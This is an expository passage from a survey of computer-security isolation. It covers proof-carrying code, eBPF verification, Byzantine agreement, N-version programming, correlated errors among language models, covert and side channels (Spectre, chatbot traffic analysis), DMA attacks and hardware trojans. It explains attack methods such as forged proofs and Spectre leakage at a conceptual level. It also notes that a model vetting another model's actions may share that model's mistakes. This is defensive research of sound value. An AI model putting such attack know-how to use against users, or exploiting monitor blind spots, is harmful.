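Native Client's validator accepted only programs that followed a fixed pattern. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a more general method, proof-carrying code. The host publishes a safety policy, and anyone who submits a program must supply a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Finding the proof may be hard, but the host only has to check it.

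In one of their examples, an operating system's kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process, made up of a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel lets the process install its own machine code to access the entry, and gives that code the tag's address, T. The data word is at T + 8. Confining the code to one region of memory would not enforce the rule, because permission to write depends on the tag's value.

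The safety policy has three parts. The precondition states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code: T and T + 8 are readable, and T + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero. A set of axioms gives the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. Finally, a procedure turns any program into a condition that, if true, makes the program safe. It starts at the end of the program and works backwards, adding whatever each instruction needs. For a slightly simplified version of Necula and Lee's program, which adds one to the data word, the result looks like this:

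| Step | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the tag at T | T is readable, T + 8 is readable, and T + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero |
| 2. Read the data word at T + 8 and add one | T + 8 is readable, and it is writable if the tag is not zero |
| 3. Stop if the tag is zero | T + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero |
| 4. Write the new value to T + 8 | T + 8 is writable |

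The condition beside step 1 covers the whole program. The kernel guarantees every part of that condition, so the proof is easy. If the programmer forgot step 3, the program would need T + 8 to be writable whatever the tag was. The kernel does not guarantee that, so the programmer could not prove it.

Necula and Lee's original program found the tag by adding 8 to its address, T, and then subtracting 8, so the proof had to show that T + 8 − 8 equals T. This is always true of whole numbers, but a processor's registers have a fixed size and wrap round to zero after their largest value. The axiom used for this step therefore applies only if T is a valid register value.

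When the program arrives, the kernel computes the condition from the machine code and checks that the proof establishes it. If an attacker has altered the code, the condition will almost certainly change too, and the proof will no longer fit. If the attacker has altered both the code and the proof and they still fit, the new program is also safe. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the program, whereas ActiveX depended entirely on that.

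Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. They tested it on packet filters, small programs that run in the kernel and pick out the network packets an application wants. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish. Checking the proof for each of four filters took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed. They were about ten times as fast as filters that the kernel interpreted one instruction at a time, which was the usual method, and about 25 per cent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets when compared with interpretation, and after 28,000 when compared with software fault isolation. On the researchers' network, 28,000 packets arrived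 in less than half a minute.

These filters had at most 47 instructions and no loops. Working backwards through a loop would never end, so *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) required the programmer to supply an invariant, a statement that is true every time a round of the loop begins. For a function that adds up a list of numbers, the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. The proof must show that the invariant is true at the start, that each round keeps it true, and that it ensures the right kind of result at the end.

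Finding the proofs was the main obstacle. Necula and Lee described their proving program as a toy, and it sometimes stopped until someone added another fact about arithmetic.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to monitor the machine or direct network traffic. It grew out of BPF, the packet-filter system that seccomp-BPF is also named after. An eBPF program normally comes with no proof, so a part of the kernel called the verifier has to establish that the program is safe.

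Before a program runs, the verifier follows the possible paths through it. According to Linux kernel documentation, the verifier tracks the range of values each register could hold and whether the register contains a number or a pointer. It must establish that the program will leave every loop, whatever the input. A loop that counts to ten passes this test, but one that waits for a particular message fails because it might run forever. The verifier must also establish that every access through a pointer falls inside the object the pointer refers to.

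*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that fails the pointer test. The program has an 800-byte buffer for two records. The first record takes up *n* bytes, where *n* is between 0 and 800. The program writes the second record immediately after it and limits its length to the remaining 800 − *n* bytes, so the second record always ends by byte 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value, 0 to 800 for the starting position and 0 to 800 for the length. Together these ranges allow a write as far as byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. Even a harmless change by the compiler can turn an acceptable program into one the verifier rejects.

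Accepting an unsafe program is a worse error than rejecting a safe one, because it can give an attacker control of the kernel. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively checked whether the verifier's guarantees were sound, partly because its developers change so much of it in every release. Researchers have proved parts of it correct, including some of its range arithmetic, and Cai and colleagues write that the tool Agni now checks that arithmetic as part of the verifier's routine tests. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) still cites a report of the verifier violating its own rules about ranges in a test version of Linux 6.19.

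### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) is a research system that reintroduces proofs for programs the verifier cannot handle. When the verifier cannot continue past a point in the program, it writes down the claim that the program reaches that point and does something unsafe. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the claim contradicts itself, and the kernel checks the proof. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step is that *n* + (800 − *n*) equals 800, which the verifier's separate ranges could not express.

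The kernel has to trust the checker, even though it does not have to trust the solver. BCF's checker had about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some made the checker read or write memory it should not have touched. Another made it accept certain proof steps without checking them. Such steps made up 7.2 per cent of the steps in the proofs that BCF's developers had used to evaluate their system.

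One faulty rule compared *y* × *a* with *x* × *a* by comparing *y* with *x* and checking the sign of *a*. This is correct for whole numbers of any size, but an 8-bit signed number can only go from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps round to −128. That makes 64 × 2 less than 0 × 2, although 64 is greater than 0 and 2 is positive. Necula and Lee's axiom had avoided the same kind of mistake with T + 8 − 8.

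In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Cai and colleagues used the faulty rule to write a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepted for every claim, even one that was obviously not contradictory. An attacker could use a forged proof like this to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

### Proofs written by language models

Cai and colleagues built a replacement checker, Keel, and proved it correct using Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a form a computer can check. A small core checks every step. This core is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The tools that help people find proofs can be complicated and unreliable, because the core rejects any incorrect proof they produce. The core is the mathematical counterpart of Anderson's mechanism, which had to be small enough to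 analyse.

It also means that a proof can come from anywhere. Existing projects convert the output of automatic solvers into Lean proofs. Cai and colleagues used two language-model tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to help write their proofs. The researchers chose the design and the theorems. The longest proof, which connects Keel's C code to its specification in Lean, has 52,398 lines. Nobody has to read them all to check whether a model made something up, because Lean would reject an invalid step.

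Keel rejected the forged proofs and did not crash, hang or leak memory when the researchers gave it 64 million altered proofs. It gave the same result as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files and checked proofs 1.3 times as fast overall. The researchers later added 13 rules for rewriting formulas, which took 633 lines of Lean and no changes to the C functions. The models also looked for bugs by comparing BCF's code with the specification, and the researchers confirmed each bug by other means, such as a failed proof or a forged proof that worked.

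As Cai and colleagues write, the correctness of their proofs does not depend on the AI tools. But the models also helped to write the program that prints Keel's finished C code. This program is part of Keel's trusted computing base, and the proofs do not cover it, though the tests provide some evidence that it works. Keel also depends on the C compiler, the eBPF verifier, and the researchers' descriptions of computer arithmetic and of the kernel's functions.

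### What if the property is wrong?

A proof shows only that a program has the stated property. Necula and Lee's policy covers memory and jumps, so a packet filter can carry a valid proof and still discard every packet its user wanted. If the eBPF verifier generates the wrong claim for Keel, Keel can correctly accept a proof that does not show that the program is safe.

The policy can also contradict itself, and then every program has a proof. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* describes how to show that a policy's rules are consistent, and how to reason about whether the host does what the policy assumes. In the table example, the kernel must pass the address of the right entry. These methods cannot establish whether the kernel's designers meant to let processes read the tag.

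Somebody therefore has to read the policy or the theorem, even if nobody reads the proof. This is practical for a rule about two words of memory. It is much harder for the request to summarise recent e-mails about an event, because it is not clear how to write down what makes a summary good.

### How many components does agreement need?

If a host has no exact test for an answer, it can give the same task to several components and compare their answers. This is common in equipment that has to keep working when a part fails. A faulty part may complicate the vote by sending different answers to different recipients.

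*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem about an army. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered. In a computer system, the generals are processors and the order might be a sensor reading.

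Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 is loyal. The commander tells him to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says that the commander told him to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | "Attack" | "Attack" |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Retreat" |
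| Lieutenant 2's report to Lieutenant 1 | "He said retreat", which is a lie | "He said retreat", which is true |
| What Lieutenant 1 has to do | Attack, as the loyal commander ordered | The same as Lieutenant 2 |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He must attack, or he would disobey a loyal commander in the first case. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat when the commander tells him to. So if the commander is a traitor who orders one to attack and the other to retreat, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

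Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered him to do, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants have the same set of reports, so they make the same choice.

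Tolerating *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Most people had assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them until Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. The number of messages the method needs also grows quickly, from nine for four generals with one traitor to 156 for seven generals with two.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier because Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

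Agreement does not make the answer right. If every processor runs the same faulty program, they will all agree on the same mistake.

### Programs that fail together

N-version programming tries to avoid this by having different people write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs.

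Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss their work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

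Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. Only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Some of the students made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct.

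Voting would still have helped. Their figures imply that a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together about 37 times in a million. If failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about one, so anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

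The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others shared. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

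More testing cannot easily justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for designers to assume it.

Cost used to be another objection, since few projects could pay several teams to write the same software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with 23 language models, finds that coding agents can now produce enough versions cheaply. That makes it more important to know whether different models make different mistakes.

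### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using results from 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When both models were wrong, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the agreement rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected at random.

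Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same input, whereas Kim and colleagues started with questions that both models had got wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure matters to a host that compares answers, because the host can detect an error when two wrong answers differ, but identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to make more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A host that picks the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than expected.

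Some of the agreement may come from the test itself. Question writers often include one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models might choose it. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count them all as wrong. Neither would easily explain why models from the same company agree more than other models of similar accuracy.

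Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers they shared, and the effect was often larger for models from its own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The same weakness could affect a system that uses one model to vet another's actions.

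## What leaks through a boundary that holds?

A host can sometimes catch a wrong answer by checking it, but the answer won't show whether the component also passed its input to somebody else. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs another person's program on private data. The customer can use wrong results as evidence to demand compensation, but will probably never find out if the program leaks the data to that person.

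Suppose the service is a tax program that reads the customer's income and returns the tax due. The operating system stops it from opening the customer's other files. Lampson's three classes of channel show how it could still leak the income:

| Class | What it includes | How the tax program could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the system stores that the service can write and an outsider can read | Put the income in a temporary file, which the owner reads before the program deletes it |
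| Legitimate | Output that the owner is supposed to receive | Hide the income in the last digits of the bill |
| Covert | Effects that nobody designed to carry information | Make the computer busy or idle in a pattern, while the owner's program measures its speed |

Some storage channels need only permission to read. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The tax program can therefore signal a 1 by opening a file that its owner is allowed to change, and a 0 by closing it. The owner's program gets the bit by trying to write to the file, which fails if the bit is 1. Lampson's solution was to move the tax program to a private copy of the file as soon as somebody else tries to write to it, so that the write always succeeds.

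He also proposed rules for confining a program. It must keep no memory between calls, or it could save the income and hand it over when its owner next called. The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program, which is impractical because even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. A less strict rule, transitivity, lets it call programs that the customer trusts or that the system also confines. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

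The remaining channels are the bill and the computer's speed. Under Lampson's masking rule, the customer determines everything the service puts into these channels. The customer can work out the bill from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. The operating system has to make the computer's speed follow a pattern the customer has chosen, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson warned that this could use a lot of computer time. A customer who can accept some leakage could instead limit how fast information leaks through the channel.

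Fixing bugs will not close these channels, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out. Removing the sharing can close them. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the example of programs that request and release memory from a common supply. Giving each program a fixed allocation removes that channel, but then one program can't use another's spare memory. Gligor also notes that covert channels matter only if the system forbids the program to release the data openly. A phone app with network access, for example, can send the data over the network instead of signaling by slowing the phone down.

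### How long does it take to leak a key?

Suppose the service signals one bit every tenth of a second by making the computer busy or leaving it idle. Without interference, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 25.6 seconds. Other programs also affect the computer's speed, so the receiver will misread some bits.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, used information theory to calculate how much still gets through. If noise flips a share *q* of the signals at random, each signal can carry at most

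*C* = 1 + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *q*)

bits. At ten signals a second, the key then takes at least 25.6/*C* seconds:

| Signals flipped | Bits per signal | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25.6 seconds |
| 10 per cent | 0.531 | 48 seconds |
| 25 per cent | 0.189 | 136 seconds |
| 50 per cent | 0 | Never |

These times assume very efficient error correction. Sending every bit three times and using the majority value would take 77 seconds and still leave about seven wrong bits in the key if 10 per cent of signals were flipped. Even so, noise that spoils a quarter of the signals delays the theft by only a couple of minutes.

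Millen showed that the effectiveness of the defence in the bottom row depends on what the spy knows. In his example, three users can each flip a switch, and the spy sees only its final position. If the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or even number of times, the spy learns nothing about the first user. But if the spy knows how many times the third user flipped it, the noise disappears and the channel carries a full bit.

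The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* called more than 100 bits a second "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings, and advised designers to make it possible to audit any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. A limit that protects an archive may do little to protect the key that decrypts it. At one bit a second, a megabyte of documents takes about three months to leak, but a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes.

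Few organisations have to make such estimates. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the US government's catalogue of security controls still includes covert channel analysis, but none of its standard baselines requires it.

### Spectre

Lampson's service leaks on purpose, but a program can also leak a secret by accident through a side channel, for example by taking longer to process one key than another. Until 2018, side channels mainly worried people who wrote encryption software, because the known attacks could reveal only data that a program was actively using.

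Spectre put all the data in a program's memory at risk. A processor can take several hundred cycles to fetch a value from main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. It also predicts which instructions will come next, starts executing them early, and discards the results if the prediction is wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work leaves traces in the cache.

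Suppose a hostile script and a bank's page are in the same browser process. The script has an array of ten entries, and the browser checks that it never reads past the end. Position 5,000, far beyond the end, holds a byte of the bank's page with the value 83. The attack works like this:

1. The script reads valid entries many times, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass.
2. The script asks for entry 5,000. While the processor waits for the array's length to arrive from main memory, it assumes the check will pass and reads the 83.
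3. The next instruction uses this byte to choose one of 256 places in the script's own memory. The processor reads place 83, which puts it in the cache.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the results, so the script never receives the 83, but place 83 stays in the cache.
5. The script times a read from each of the 256 places. Place 83 is the fastest, so the secret byte was 83.

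Kocher and colleagues wrote JavaScript that read data from the memory of the browser process running it, even though the browser's check was correct and the processor produced the right final result. They confirmed that Intel, AMD and several ARM-based processors were vulnerable.

In 2019, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* that checks by a language or its engine, as in Java and WebAssembly, could no longer keep data secret from other code in the same process on the processors of the time. In most languages that let a program measure time, an attacker could build a function that read any part of the process's memory. Their JavaScript attack read more than 10 bytes a second using a coarse clock, enough to steal a 256-bit key in about three seconds.

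Browser makers made their clocks coarser to hide the difference between a fast read and a slow one. This slows attackers but does not stop them, because they can repeat the measurement until the total difference is large enough to detect. If one read is 100 nanoseconds slower than another, a clock that ticks every 100 microseconds usually won't show the difference, but over 1,000 repetitions it adds up to a whole tick. A script could also build its own clock by having one thread count while another worked, so Chrome disabled the shared memory that such threads needed.

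Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, also tried to stop the processor from reading secrets. Making it wait at every branch, where a program chooses between two paths, slowed a set of JavaScript benchmarks by a factor of 2.8. A faster method used arithmetic instead of a branch, as Wahbe and colleagues had in 1993. It multiplied any out-of-range array position by zero, so a processor that guessed the wrong path could read only the array's first entry. The slowdown was 10 per cent, or 19 per cent when they extended the idea to other kinds of check. The extra arithmetic never changes a program's results, and an engineer improving the compiler accidentally removed some of it.

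"Spectre is here to stay" considers several software fixes and finds none that stops the variant of Spectre in which the processor reads an old value before an earlier write has taken effect. Chrome shipped some of these fixes, then turned to Site Isolation, which puts different sites in separate processes. Separate processes do not stop every Spectre attack, since Kocher and colleagues also read another program's memory from outside its process. To do so, they had to find suitable instructions in the victim's own code, whereas a hostile script can supply its own.

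### Labels that follow the data

Running the tax program in a separate process does not stop it from leaking information through its bill, because the bill has to reach the program's owner. Access control decides who may read the income, but not what a program does with it afterwards. Encryption does not help either, because the tax program has to read the income to do its job. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, observe that neither access control nor encryption directly enforces rules about where information may go.

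Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label wherever the data goes. The standard model, by Denning (1976), has a set of labels, a rule for combining them, and a list of which labels' data may flow to which other labels. The result of a calculation gets the combined label of its inputs. Information flows whenever one value affects another, even if the program never copies the first value. In an example from Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a program sets *y* to 1 if *x* is 1, so *y* can reveal something about *x*.

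Consider a program that handles a salary of 48,000, labelled "payroll", and an allowance of 3,000, labelled "public":

| Step | Result | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the salary and the allowance | 51,000 | Payroll | One of the inputs is payroll data |
| 2. Set a flag to "no", then change it to "yes" if the total is over 50,000 | "Yes" | Payroll | The flag depends on the total |
| 3. Publish the flag on a website | Refused | | Payroll data may not flow to a public place |

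It is easy to get the second step wrong by updating labels only when an instruction runs. If the salary were 40,000, the instruction that changes the flag would not run, so the flag would stay "no" and stay marked public. Anyone who read it would learn that the salary was at most 47,000. Checking the program before it runs avoids this, because the checker can examine both the case where the instruction runs and the case where it doesn't.

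Strict labels would also block useful results, such as the company's average salary, so these systems allow declassification, in which trusted code removes a restriction. Whoever writes that code has to consider what people can infer from several releases together. Suppose ten employees earn 37,000 on average, and the average rises to 38,000 when an eleventh joins. Anyone who sees both averages can subtract the old salary total, 370,000, from the new one, 418,000, and find that the newcomer earns 48,000.

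Labels also tend to accumulate, because combining them only adds restrictions. If a program reads payroll, medical and legal files to write a report, only someone with access to all three may read the report, even if it contains only the date of the next meeting. The same happens to logs and error messages, until the program can release almost nothing. Developers can add more declassification, but security then depends on that code too. This is partly why languages with these checks are not widely used. RLBox's tainted values in Firefox are easier to use because a developer's check removes the label immediately.

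The bill's label would include the customer's income, so trusted code would still have to make an exception and declassify the bill. If that code allows only a few fixed prices, the tax program can leak at most a few bits per bill.

### Language-model services that leak

Labels on a program's data usually do not cover how long the program takes or how large its messages are, and both can reveal what people ask a language model. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) groups the known side channels in chatbots by what the attacker measures: how long the model takes to reply, whether it reuses earlier work, or how large its encrypted messages are.

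Chatbots usually send a reply as they produce it, one or more tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Encryption hides the text but normally preserves differences in length, so a message containing "unfortunately" is ten bytes longer than one containing "yes". Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can see the size of each message and the time between messages.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this was enough to identify a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 models 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question held back from training. On a measure where a perfect classifier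 scores 100 per cent, the best classifier scored more than 97 per cent for 17 of the models. The lowest score for any model was 71 per cent.

They also projected that, for the same 17 models, an attacker could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on that topic. A test on 11,716 unrelated questions is thin evidence for this. If the classifier wrongly flagged one question in 11,716, then among 50,000 unrelated conversations and five about money laundering, it would find one of the five and raise about four false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively. But they also found that more training data improved the attack, and a real attacker could watch the same person repeatedly.

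They tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5 per cent | 92.9 per cent |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2 per cent | 94.8 per cent |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1 per cent | 93.3 per cent |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake messages keep the reply fast but typically double or triple the traffic. Sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate, much like Lampson's masking, would give stronger protection but would delay replies and use more bandwidth.

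OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random text. McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably reduced the attack enough that it was not a practical risk for the time being. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

Another leak comes from reusing work between requests. When two prompts begin with the same text, a provider can reuse its stored calculations for that text, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share this store, one of them can send a guess and time the reply to learn whether someone else recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) notes that turning off the store stops the leak completely. A provider could also keep the store but delay the faster replies, which would still save processing time but wouldn't benefit users.

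*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have instead given each account or organisation its own store. The paper investigates whether this protection fails when customers go through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. If OpenRouter sends everyone's requests under its own account, a provider that separates accounts may treat all those people as one customer.

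Models that run on the user's own computer raise the same problem. According to Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, the browser will likely reuse a large model for several purposes, and side channels will probably reveal something about earlier inputs. The guidelines therefore call for separate sessions, which is close to Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls.

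## How do systems live with hardware they do not trust?

Processes stay apart because the processor applies the kernel's address maps to every instruction it runs. But network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors also use main memory. They come from many companies, and many run their own software.

### Peripherals that read main memory

Most fast peripherals, such as network cards, use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory themselves, so the processor doesn't have to spend time copying each byte. Without further protection, a card with DMA can read any program's passwords or change the kernel's code, so the card and its software belong to the trusted computing base. FireWire, an early competitor to USB, gave the same access to devices outside the case, and researchers showed that a plugged-in device could steal encryption keys.

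The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between the peripherals and main memory. It does for devices what address maps do for processes. The operating system can keep a table for each device, with memory divided into pages of 4,096 bytes. Suppose a network card has to send a packet stored in page 812 of main memory:

1. The operating system adds an entry to the card's table, which says that the card's page 5 is page 812 of main memory and that the card may only read it.
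2. It tells the card that the packet starts at byte 1,024 of page 5.
3. The card requests that address. The IOMMU finds the entry, replaces page 5 with page 812 and lets the read go ahead.
4. The card reports that it has sent the packet, and the operating system deletes the entry.

If the card tries to write to page 5, or to read page 6, the IOMMU refuses.

Many people believed this had solved the problem. In *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested that belief by building a device that worked as an ordinary Intel network card but could also attack its host. They fitted one inside a laptop docking station that connected through Thunderbolt, which gives external devices DMA and can use the same socket as a USB-C charger.

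| System | How it used the IOMMU | What the device could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | Not at all | All memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only for an optional feature that protects a separate store of secrets | Almost all of the main system's memory |
| macOS | On by default, with one table for all devices | Other devices' data, including private network traffic before encryption |
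| FreeBSD | Off by default, with a table for each device | Control data stored beside its own packets |
| Linux | Off by default, with a table for each device | Other kernel data in the same pages as its packets |

Even where the IOMMU was on, it controlled access by the page, which was often too large a unit. On macOS, 16 network buffers of 256 bytes each fit in a page. Some buffers contained the address of a function for the kernel to call once it had finished with the buffer. A card with access to the packet could change this address and make the kernel run other code. Markettos and colleagues used this to take full control of a Mac. Linux kept such addresses on separate pages, but its 2,048-byte packet buffers could share a page with unrelated kernel data. The card could keep the page open by never reporting that it had sent a packet, and then read whatever the kernel put there next.

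Linux also let devices translate addresses themselves to save time. On machines that supported this feature, the IOMMU did not check requests marked as already translated, so a device that reported having the feature could reach all of memory.

Operating systems had left these gaps partly for speed. A 40-gigabit network card can handle up to 60 million packets a second, and strict protection requires adding and removing an IOMMU entry for each one. Markettos and colleagues cite a finding that waiting for the IOMMU to discard each old entry can reduce throughput by as much as 80 per cent. The system could instead copy packets to and from pages reserved for the device, which would expose no other data, but copying also takes time. CHERI's pointers can cover a memory range of any length, but an IOMMU would need new hardware to do the same.

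By 2019, Apple had fixed the attack that took control of a Mac, and Microsoft had started using the IOMMU to protect new computers from Thunderbolt devices. Intel changed Linux to turn on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and turn off self-translation. FreeBSD's developers replied that their security team did not respond to threats from malicious peripherals.

None of these changes makes device drivers safe. Like the Firefox code that called libjpeg, drivers are written as if the component they communicate with can be trusted. The operating system chooses a driver based on the identity a device reports, so a malicious device can select the weakest of thousands of drivers.

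### Chips with a hidden trigger

The IOMMU is itself a circuit, and thousands of engineers may have access to a chip before it reaches a customer. One of them could add a hardware trojan, a small circuit that stays inactive until it receives a trigger and then, for example, switches off memory protection.

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) reviews known cases of faulty security hardware and reports that investigators eventually attributed them to honest mistakes. The mistakes still did damage. For instance, faulty random number generators in smartcards let researchers break 184 keys that Taiwanese citizens used for digital certificates.

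Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a deliberate trojan. Suppose the trigger is a single 64-bit number, one of about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values. The attacker knows the number and needs to send it only once, but testers have to search for it. Simulating a chip is slow, so say they try 100,000 random inputs a second. After a year, they will have tried about 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> inputs and have about a one in six million chance of having found the trigger. If they tested the finished chip at a billion inputs a second, the chance would be about one in 600.

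Testers can instead look for parts of the circuit that their tests never use. Hicks and others proposed a method for this, called Unused Circuit Identification (UCI). Sturton, Hicks and colleagues then built malicious circuits that passed the design tests without UCI flagging them (*Defeating UCI*, 2011).

In 2011, Waksman and Sethumadhavan assumed that any unit of a chip might contain a trojan and tried to stop the trigger from reaching the trojan.

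Some trojans could escape testing by staying inactive until a counter runs out. A 40-bit counter that goes up a billion times a second takes about 18 minutes to run out, whereas a design test may cover only 10 million ticks, or a hundredth of a second on the finished chip. The defence resets the counter by briefly cutting the power to each unit before the unit has run for longer than the tests did. Anything the unit needs to continue has to be saved outside it first.

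Other trojans are triggered by a particular value, so the defence scrambles the unit's inputs. Suppose a unit squares numbers and its trigger is 7. When an attacker sends 7, the surrounding circuit multiplies it by a random number, say 3, and passes 21 to the unit. The unit returns 441, and the circuit divides this by 9 (3 squared) to get 49, the square of 7. With 64-bit values, scrambling is about as likely to produce the trigger by chance as a tester is to guess it.

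A trigger can also be a sequence, such as 50 memory requests in a certain order. Fifty different requests have about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> possible orders, so shuffling them is extremely unlikely to produce the order that sets off the trigger. Where the program needs the requests in order, the defence inserts dummy requests instead.

On a prototype microcontroller, these protections increased chip area by less than 8 per cent. Scrambling worked for every unit except the adder, which needed a second copy as a check. More complicated calculations are harder to scramble with little overhead, and a unit can keep counting across power cuts if its memory survives them. The method also needs a trustworthy designer to add the protective circuits last, when nobody else can change the design. It does not protect against a factory that builds something different from the design.

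### Splitting a key among chips

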